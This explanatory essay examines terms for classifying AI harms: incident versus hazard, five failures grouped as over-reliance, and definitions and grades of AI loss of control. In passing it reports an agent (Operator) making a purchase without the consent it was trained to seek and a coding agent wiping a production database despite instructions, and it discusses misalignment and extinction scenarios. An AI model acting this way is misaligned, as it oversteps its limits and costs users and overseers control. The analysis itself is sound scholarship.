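# Shared Terms and Independent Dimensions for Classifying AI Harms

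## Harms, hazards, failures and the words used for them

AI harms are the injuries, losses and damage that people, organisations, property or the environment suffer through the development or use of artificial intelligence. Journalists report them, public databases collect the reports, and researchers and regulators classify the cases with taxonomies, which are sets of categories or questions. The classification affects which cases count as the same problem, and often who has to fix it. It is difficult from the start because the people doing it use the words harm, risk, hazard and incident in different senses.

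Suppose a fraudster uses AI software to clone the voice of a bank customer's relative, then phones the customer to ask for money. The customer is about to send it when a bank employee recognises the scam and stops the transfer before any money leaves the account. Two analysts who agree on these facts can correctly classify the case differently if they use different published definitions. One files it as an AI incident under the definition of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms and near harms. The other files it as an AI hazard under the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes widely used policy standards.

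### From hazard to harm

The terms are easier to tell apart when listed in causal order. Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a checklist for software designers, gives the example of an automatic door that has no accessible override button and fails to detect a wheelchair during an emergency evacuation.

A hazard is something that could cause harm but has not yet done so. The door is a hazard from the day the builders install it because it sometimes misses wheelchairs, even if nobody in a wheelchair ever comes near it. On the day of the fire, the sensor misses the wheelchair and nobody can open the door by hand. These are failure modes, the specific ways in which a system, or the people and institutions around it, went wrong. If smoke then injures the person behind the door, the injury is the harm and the event is an incident. If a firefighter forces the door in time, the event is a near miss, because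 it could have caused harm but, by chance or intervention, did not. The full sequence therefore runs from hazard to failure to event to harm, and a near miss ends before the last step.

Risk is an estimate that someone makes beforehand about this whole chain, not a link in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a function of how large a harm would be and how likely it is. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and places what it calls risk sources before harms in the causal chain.

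A harm can also leave a new hazard behind. According to a 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, an AI medical scribe, a program that writes up a doctor's appointments, reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The patient's distress is a harm that has already happened, and the false claim remains a hazard for as long as another doctor might read it and act on it.

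### Lists that mix the levels

Published taxonomies often put items from different points on the chain into one list. Pownall and Kanayama (2025) make this criticism in *Risks vs. Harms*, written for AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents. Their lead example is the Microsoft checklist, which lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. They are right about this example, because a missing override button on the door hurts nobody until somebody needs it. Microsoft's table puts the actual harm, physical injury, in the heading, while the "Harm" column underneath lists possible causes of injury, such as overreliance on safety features. Further down, the same column includes identity theft, which is a loss, and predictive policing, which is a practice. Another Microsoft page, *Types of AI harm*, lists overreliance and inaccurate output as harms.

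An analyst who applies the checklist to the door could reasonably choose either inadequate fail-safes or physical injury, and two analysts may well choose differently. If they choose both, their totals will count causes and effects together.

*List of Harms*, an adaptation of the Microsoft table for machine learning, has separate columns for hazard and harm. It lists inadequate testing as a hazard and injury as a harm, with the example of an autonomous vehicle that failed to recognise a pedestrian on a public road and killed them. The separation is incomplete, because the harm column still includes "misguided trust in automation", a state of mind that may not hurt anyone.

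Some of the criticism in the Pownall and Kanayama article holds up less well. They also fault Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, for including security breaches among harms, but security breaches are not among that paper's six types of risk. The phrase probably comes from a NIST figure that Critch and Russell reproduce with their own annotations. Pownall and Kanayama describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out likelihood. They say that industry and academia regularly confuse the terms, but they support this with a handful of examples and no count.

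### Two definitions of an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that other repositories largely inherit their definitions from the AI Incident Database and the OECD, so these two sources matter more than most.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, which in practice means that the same harm would probably not have happened without it. An event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot before it injures anyone. If the robot detects its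 own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a safeguard worked. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops is one of the guide's examples of near harm. Hazards and concerns that have not produced a qualifying event are classified separately as "issues".

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, and Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards.

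Applied to the same cases, the two definitions come apart in several places:

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic door traps and injures a wheelchair user | Incident | Incident |
| Bank employee stops a voice-cloning scam | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| Robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if injury was plausible |
| Paper demonstrates a theoretical attack on a class of models | Issue | Hazard, if an attack is plausible |
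| Developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material | Probably outside scope, unless the AI system itself helped cause the harm | Incident |

The word "alleged" marks another difference. The database records public allegations without determining whether they are true, whereas the OECD wording requires that harm actually followed. The gap is narrower in practice because the OECD's own tracker relies on news coverage that it does not independently verify, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort the coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary of each event and then article by article. If two of three articles about an "incident" are classified as hazards, the event is reclassified as a hazard.

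In one set of classifications in the AI Incident Database, analysts recorded whether each of 100 incidents had caused harm. They found harm in 41 cases and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. The OECD rule would remove the 15 near misses from the incident total. It would also leave the 44 unclear cases with no clear category, which suggests that thin reporting is at least as big an obstacle to a reliable count as the choice of definition.

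Definitions of "incident" show no sign of converging. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed the question as an open problem. Laws that require companies to report incidents add their own, narrower definitions.

### Categories and dimensions

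A database can avoid much of this disagreement by recording whether each event harmed anyone. Readers can then filter for completed harms, near misses or both. This treats harm as a dimension recorded for every event, instead of sorting each event into exactly one category.

Critch and Russell built a good classification of societal-scale harms, a decision tree that sorts them into six types. The analyst first asks whether one unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the case is "diffusion of responsibility". Otherwise the analyst asks, in order, whether the creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. Each answer leads either to a type or to the next question. Every case therefore gets exactly one type, and the counts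 for each type add up to the total number of cases.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy asks its questions in sequence, so the later ones apply to only some cases. If a government agency foresees harm from its software and carries on regardless, the case is classed as "willful indifference", alongside any company that did the same, because the analyst asks about state actors only after finding an intention to harm. The totals for the six categories therefore can't show how many cases involved a state. Critch and Russell acknowledge that being exhaustive doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since one based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive but would have no analytical value.

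A classification with independent dimensions applies every question to every case. The AI Incident Database's second question, for its sample of 100, was about intent, and it recorded 72 cases as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Two questions with three possible answers each give nine combinations, so a researcher can count how many of the deliberate acts ended as near misses. A single list of categories would show this only if someone had created a category for that combination in advance.

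Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions for classifying AI harms, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, including severity, geographic scale, reversibility and timeframe. Another dimension, materialisation, records whether a harm is potential or actual. It is not independent of severity, because the suggested severity levels include "hazard" and "serious incident", which already indicate whether the harm has occurred. Applying a taxonomy also takes labour. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full collection.

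Sidhu and colleagues nonetheless defend having several taxonomies at once. They argue that competing definitions of an incident cause friction because legal obligations depend on them and someone must eventually reconcile them. Taxonomies, in their view, can coexist if one classifies why an incident happened and another classifies what harm it did. That seems right, provided that each taxonomy addresses only its own question, which the Microsoft checklist fails to do.

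### Testing a term

Psychology and philosophy have some older tools for finding out whether a word is doing its job.

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two things differ because their names do. In AI taxonomies, the words "risk" and "harm" can both lead to the jingle fallacy. Gipiškis and colleagues use "risk" for a combination of probability and severity, and note that the "risks" in other catalogues, such as the AI Risk Repository, correspond to what they call risk sources. Perset and Aranda use "harm" for potential as well as actual harm. The jangle fallacy can arise too, because Gipiškis and colleagues observe that some international standards use "hazard" and others use "risk source" for essentially the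 same thing. A reader who searches for one term will miss work that uses the other.

In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the contested word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If the two analysts of the voice-cloning scam can't say "incident" or "hazard", they have nothing left to dispute about the event itself. They might still disagree about whether a public archive should include events in which nobody lost anything, but that is a real disagreement about policy, and it is easier to discuss without the contested words. The medical scribe case could turn out differently. Suppose two readers dispute whether the false entry was an "AI failure", and the ban reveals that one thinks the doctor had a fair chance to catch the error while the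 other does not. Their dispute was then about more than the word. The replacement words may also be ambiguous, so the parties sometimes have to repeat the test.

Rudolf Carnap's account of explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), is a guide to replacing a bad term. Explication means substituting a precise concept for a vague one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to take its place, exact, fruitful (helpful in formulating general findings), and as simple as the other three requirements allow. His example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales, although people once called them fish in everyday speech.

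The database's "near harm" is an explication of the everyday "close call", and it does well on these criteria. It loses some similarity, because most people would call the robot that shuts itself down a close call. But an editor can check Atherton and McGregor's condition, which is whether something outside the system prevented the harm. The condition is also fruitful, since it separates systems whose safeguards worked from systems that avoided harm by luck, and it takes only a sentence to state. The OECD's "could plausibly lead" is simpler and closer to ordinary speech, but it has no threshold for plausibility, so two careful analysts can reach opposite answers about the same robot. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but not true or false. A regulator who wants early warning of anything that might go wrong could reasonably accept the vaguer concept,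 but a researcher who wants to compare counts from one year to the next needs the more exact one.

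## The different failures called over-reliance

Microsoft's checklists include overreliance as a harm, but people use the word for at least five different failures. A person accepts a wrong output. Another misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A professional loses a skill because the software now does that work. A chatbot user becomes emotionally dependent on it. An institution can no longer work without the system. These failures arise in different ways, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse.

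### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguished between relying on automation too much and too little. It used "misuse" for over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse in this sense is an honest mistake, whereas AI policy documents usually use the word for fraud, hacking and other malicious use. The paper also used "abuse" for cases where designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effects on human performance.

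*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. According to the paper, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused its automated navigation system when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. The example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, notes that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

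### Accepting a wrong output

An error of commission occurs when a person acts on a wrong output that they could have checked or rejected, and the mistake becomes part of a decision. In one well-known example, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases invented by a language model. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, defines over-reliance in this way, as users accepting incorrect AI outputs.

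To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were correct. Suppose an AI system advises a user on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is wrong in 20 of them. The user follows 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones. Over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

This user followed the AI 84 times out of 100, close to its 80% accuracy, but made 20 mistakes. The AI would have made as many alone, so the human review did not reduce the total. Another user could also follow it 84 times by accepting all 80 correct recommendations and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. That user would make only 4 mistakes, with 20% over-reliance and no under-reliance. The rate of agreement can't distinguish these two users, so their decisions have to be scored against the right answers.

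Even this score can exaggerate the AI's influence, because the user might have reached the same answer alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe two measures that compare a user's answers before and after seeing the advice. One is the switch fraction, which is how often users abandon their own answer for the AI's. The other is the weight of advice, for numerical estimates:

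weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a user first estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 140 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.75. Neither measure alone shows whether the user should have moved toward the AI's estimate.

Both work less well for chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, its influence may build up over many turns, and a question about a career has no correct answer to check against. They propose instead that a user over-relies if they rely on the model and don't achieve the outcome they wanted. This definition can be applied to essays and life advice, but it also counts bad luck as over-reliance, such as when a patient follows sound medical advice and doesn't recover.

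Designers can reduce errors of commission by showing how uncertain the system is, making answers easy to check, or asking users to commit to their own answer first. They should track both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the example, correct recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so an extra confirmation step that cut over-reliance from 60% to 30% but raised under-reliance from 10% to 25% would increase the user's mistakes from 20 to 26.

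### Missing what the system did not flag

In an error of omission, the system gives no warning and the person takes no action. The software monitors for problems and usually finds them, so the person comes to treat its silence as an all-clear and looks less carefully. When the software then misses a problem, the person misses it too. The grounding of the Royal Majesty was largely an error of this kind, since the crew failed to intervene when they should have. The definition that Passi and Vorvoreanu use doesn't obviously cover such errors, because there is no incorrect output to accept unless silence counts as one.

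To measure omission, an experimenter takes a set of problems that the system fails to flag and subtracts the share that people miss without the system from the share they miss with it. This accounts for problems that people would miss anyway, such as a faint tumour that is hard to see with or without software. Outside an experiment, omissions are hard to count because a missed tumour leaves no record until somebody finds it later.

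*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps for them. It cites another in which doctors detected less on breast X-rays when they expected AI support. Both results fit the idea that people search less when they think software is searching too, but Budzyń and colleagues caution that such early experiments need confirmation in real clinical practice.

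Displaying the AI's uncertainty does little here, because there is no output to attach it to. It would make more sense to have doctors search an image before the software marks it, and to tell them which kinds of case the software tends to miss. Lighter workloads may also help, since Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. Engineers could also make the software flag more cases, but this would reduce errors of omission while adding errors of commission, because the extra false alarms would give users more wrong outputs to accept.

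### Losing a skill

Skill loss can occur even when the AI makes no mistakes. When the AI takes over part of a task, the person practises that part less or with less attention, and their unaided performance declines. The loss does damage only when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

Researchers can measure the loss of unaided skill by testing people repeatedly with the AI switched off. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) calculate a rate by dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between two tests. A negative rate means the person is getting worse. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, but a Polish study of colonoscopy provides the kind of real data it requires.

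Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on randomly scheduled days. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors carried them out, each with experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. By Di Santi and Florida's formula, the doctors were losing about 2 percentage points a month, although two short periods can't show whether a decline would continue.

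The result has several other possible explanations. The centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have found less. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as the only direct evidence of clinical deskilling its search found, and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

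Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
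| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The inexperienced doctors' figures are hard to interpret because the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' figures are better evidence against lasting deskilling, although this study counted polyps by size and the Polish study counted adenomas.

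The timing of the tests may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost some attention or motivation, and "deskilling" is the wrong word. Testing the same doctors again after several months without AI would help settle this.

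Regular practice without the system is the obvious remedy for real skill loss. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) also suggest AI feedback that exercises users' memory, attention and critical thinking. Making the AI more accurate would reduce errors of commission, but it could speed up skill loss by giving people less reason to practise. Some losses may be acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that slower mental arithmetic matters little when calculators are reliable, but a decline in critical thinking would also make people worse at judging the AI's answers.

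### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Emotional dependence usually begins when a person turns to a chatbot for comfort, finds it available, sympathetic and helpful, and comes back. Over time they may turn to it before anyone else, let it decide what their feelings mean, or withdraw from other people. A change in the chatbot can then be painful. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Concern has also grown since a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user.

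The measure that gave 60% and 10% can't be used here, because it requires somebody to sort the outputs into right and wrong, and "I'm here for you" is neither. A user could receive a year of kind and sensible replies, none of them wrong, and still be unable to get through a bad evening without the chatbot. The over-reliance rate would be undefined, because there would be no wrong outputs to divide by. Counting hours of use wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to decide how much comfort is too much.

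Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) look instead at the character of the reliance in their study of AI companions, *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They consider reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They turned this definition into 14 behaviours that a reader can recognise in a conversation, such as asking the chatbot to judge one's feelings or claiming that nobody else can meet one's needs. They separately list 35 harms, including distress, loss of autonomy and damaged relationships. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the AI, so grief that the user only describes to the chatbot doesn't count.

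Five annotators applied the lists to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika had donated to researchers. Three to five of them read each conversation, and their agreement was fairly good (a median alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. The annotators found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

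The two most frequent behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion. Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself, so the 63.2% figure is not the share of users who were over-reliant. Behaviour closer to their definition of over-reliance was rare: 16 claims that the chatbot was uniquely important, 5 statements about not needing to talk to others, and one case of compulsive return. Compulsive use is hard to see in a transcript, and usage logs might show it better.

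The two lists also overlap, since "emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms. These labels occurred together 11 times, and those pairs are partly the same thing counted twice, which makes the link between over-reliance and harm look stronger than it is. Even without this overlap, donated conversations couldn't show that the behaviour caused the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend responses that match the pattern. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask for the user's own view before giving advice. If a user is withdrawing from others, it could encourage them to seek support elsewhere. They acknowledge that a company would have to monitor very intimate conversations and might disrupt a relationship that was helping someone.

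### An institution with no way back

Suppose a hospital introduces diagnostic software and reorganises its departments around it. Managers stop maintaining the old procedure and don't replace the staff who knew it. The remaining doctors may all check the software's output and reject its mistakes, but if the supplier withdraws the product, the hospital can't treat patients at its normal rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the early stages of this process, in which departments restructure their work around AI and reduce human oversight. They add that many organisations may buy the same system, so one fault would disrupt them all at once. They don't offer a measure of the problem, but a simple one would be a drill in which managers switch the system off for a shift and record how much of the normal work staff can complete safely. The doctors' individual scores can't replace this drill, because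 a hospital whose doctors never accept a wrong output could still fail it.

The remedies are mostly up to managers, who can maintain a manual procedure, employ enough people who know how to use it, and arrange a second supplier. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" describes this failure better than "misuse", because the people who made the decisive choices may never have operated the system.

### One word for all five

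There is a reasonable case for keeping one umbrella term. Ibrahim and colleagues find that definitions from different disciplines have three points in common: over-reliance is typically unintentional, comes from misaligned trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures in judgement or oversight. The failures can share causes, since fluent and agreeable language may encourage people to believe a chatbot and to become attached to it. A single term may also attract more attention to these failures. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who treat deskilling and addiction as separate results of over-reliance, found only 10 papers on such cognitive and mental health risks among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025.

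The three points fit some of the failures much better than others:

| Failure | Unintentional? | Misaligned trust or expectations? | Measurable failure of judgement or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong output | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Missing what the system did not flag | Usually | Yes | Yes, if someone finds the missed case |
| Losing a skill | Usually | Not necessarily | Only when the system is off or wrong |
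| Emotional dependence | Not always | Sometimes | Not necessarily |
| Institution with no way back | Often a deliberate decision | Not necessarily | Only in a breakdown or a drill |

A doctor could trust an excellent system exactly as much as it deserves and still lose the skill of working without it. Ibrahim and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from "overdependence", a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgement, and say that either can occur without the other. The definitions of over-reliance therefore converge on errors of commission and omission, a narrower range of failures than the term covers in general use.

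Researchers agree much less about dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of problematic use of generative AI. A search in July 2025 returned 1,664 records, and 37 studies met the review's criteria. Almost all were surveys, 17 came from China, and 20 used college or university students. Sixteen studies treated the problem as addiction or compulsive use, nine as cognitive over-reliance and six as emotional dependence, with two studies in more than one group. Eight gave no definition.

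The questionnaires often didn't match the definitions. Of the six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four measured it with scales based on addiction, and only one clearly measured emotional attachment. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". Another study used items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Two studies can therefore both report a score for "AI dependence" without measuring the same thing, which is an example of the jingle fallacy. Dagnino and colleagues also warn against treating all reliance as a disorder. Some questionnaires ask whether people prefer to use AI to find information, but agreeing may only mean that they find it useful.

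These findings are compatible with the convergence that Ibrahim and colleagues report. Dagnino and colleagues searched for terms such as "addiction", "compulsive" and "AI dependence", but not for "over-reliance", so they probably missed many experiments on how people take advice from AI. The two groups largely described different research, one on decisions and the other on habits and attachments.

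The difference also affects which failures incident databases can record. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not decline. The study defined over-reliance as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", which fits an invented court case or an unnoticed navigation fault. But a gradual loss of skill seldom produces a reportable event, and an attachment to a chatbot may involve nothing to verify. These slower failures would still be missed if each incident were also checked for oversight, meaning whether anyone could have stopped it. Finding them takes repeated tests, usage records and drills.

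## The different failures called loss of control

People use "loss of control" for a coding tool that ignores an instruction, a machine that nobody can switch off, and a society that slowly stops serving its members. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that most writing on the subject never defines control. For example, a RAND report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, but doesn't explain what having control means. Without such an explanation, it is impossible to assess some critics' reply that nobody can lose control over AI because nobody ever had it.

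### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. The definition also excludes traveling faster than light, which isn't plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably. The meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on the context, so two analysts could accept the definition and still disagree about a system that works nine days out of ten.

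This definition treats control as relative to whoever has the goal, which may be a person, a company, a government or even a sufficiently autonomous AI system. If a delivery driver steals his truck and its cargo, the driver is in control and the company isn't. Whether control was lost therefore depends on whose control we mean and over which goal.

The account has four requirements, which draw on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. An office heating system illustrates all four. Suppose a manager wants to keep the office between 18 and 22°C.

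Someone must be able to set and change goals. If two firms share the office and neither may set the thermostat without the other's consent, a disagreement about the temperature leaves the heating without a target, and the office is cold even though the equipment works.

The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target, turns the boiler on or off, and measures again. If the sensor hangs above a photocopier, it may read 21°C while the office is at 15°C, so the boiler stays off.

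Even a perfect control loop fails if it lacks the capacity to counter disturbances. In a blizzard, the boiler could run at full power while the temperature falls to 14°C. Under the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs a sufficient response to every disturbance that could push it off course. Capacity includes speed as well as strength, so a thermostat that takes one reading a day also lacks it.

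Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole. If the manager pays a contractor to run the boiler, with a bonus for every litre of fuel saved, the contractor may keep the office at 16°C. The manager has then lost control of the office temperature, even though the contractor has achieved his own goal.

A bigger boiler would solve only the blizzard problem. The others need a rule for settling disagreements, a better place for the sensor, and a different contract. But the four failures overlap more in practice than this example suggests. If the contractor earns his bonus by capping the boiler at half power, the case is also a failure of capacity, because Chin and colleagues count power that a system has but won't use as power it lacks. They see a similar overlap in NASA's loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's rubber seals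 couldn't cope with the cold, a failure of capacity, but managers launched anyway under pressure to keep to a schedule, a failure of alignment. An analyst who has to choose one of the four will choose differently depending on whether the question is what broke or why.

AI can undermine any of the four requirements. Some chatbot users have developed delusions and pursued goals they could never achieve. Errors in facial recognition have led police to arrest the wrong people. Courts face fake evidence that takes much less work to generate than to check. An Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. Chin and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study as an example of reduced capacity, so the same finding can count as evidence of both over-reliance and loss of control.

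### Control of the AI and control of what matters

Most definitions of loss of control concern the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues focus more on whether people keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, friendships or a decent service. People can lose either kind of control without losing the other.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first. The user briefly lost control of the agent, but if he could return the item for a refund, he kept control of his household budget, which is probably what he cared about.

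The payments company Klarna had the opposite problem, losing control of its service quality while keeping control of its AI. In 2024 it reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. The company reduced its workforce. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and began hiring again.

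Klarna's case supports one of Chin and colleagues' more important claims, that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. It also shows why a remedy for one kind of loss may not help with the other. An off switch would have helped Operator's user. Klarna could already switch its assistant off at any time, but it would then have had too few people to answer the phones.

### How bad, and how hard to stop

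Stix and colleagues worried that policymakers had no definition they could act on. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They compared those 12 by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way.

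They then divided the range into three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this grade, including pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.
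- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Only the last two grades count as loss of control. Operator's purchase is therefore a deviation, and so is the incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing.

The two axes are a good idea, but the data don't really use them. Stix and colleagues measured both by economic cost, and because the scenarios said little about persistence, they used the same estimate for each. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

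score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1.4 billion scores 62 for both severity and persistence. A two-day national blackout and a slow local poisoning that lasts for years could cost the same amount, and they would then appear at the same point on the graph. The graph can't show whether severe events are usually persistent, because the method gives each event the same score for severity and persistence.

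The justification for the lower threshold is also weak. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it, so Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to smaller events. But researchers who write about catastrophic risks naturally describe catastrophes, so the absence of small events is better evidence of what worries them than of what the phrase means. A threshold is still useful in practice, because a government can't treat every minor deviation, such as an unwanted purchase, as a national emergency. Stix and colleagues acknowledge, though, that some deviations may be early warnings of something much worse.

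### Misalignment and malfunction

Loss of control can have different causes. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, which roughly means that a system pursues something its developers or users didn't intend. It could also be what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, which is unrelated to misalignment.

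An AI system that manages a power grid could cut off a city because it learned to protect the equipment at the expense of the people who need electricity, or because a software fault corrupted its readings. The residents would lose power either way, but better training might correct only the first problem. Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, since malfunctions might still occasionally occur.

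They recommend precautions that don't depend on knowing the cause in advance. Operators should consider whether to use AI in a high-stakes setting, give it only the tools it needs for the task, and restrict its permissions to the minimum. An AI grid manager that can't disconnect a hospital without human approval can't do so on its own, whether through misalignment or by mistake. The drawback is slower action in an emergency when nobody is available to approve it.

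### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

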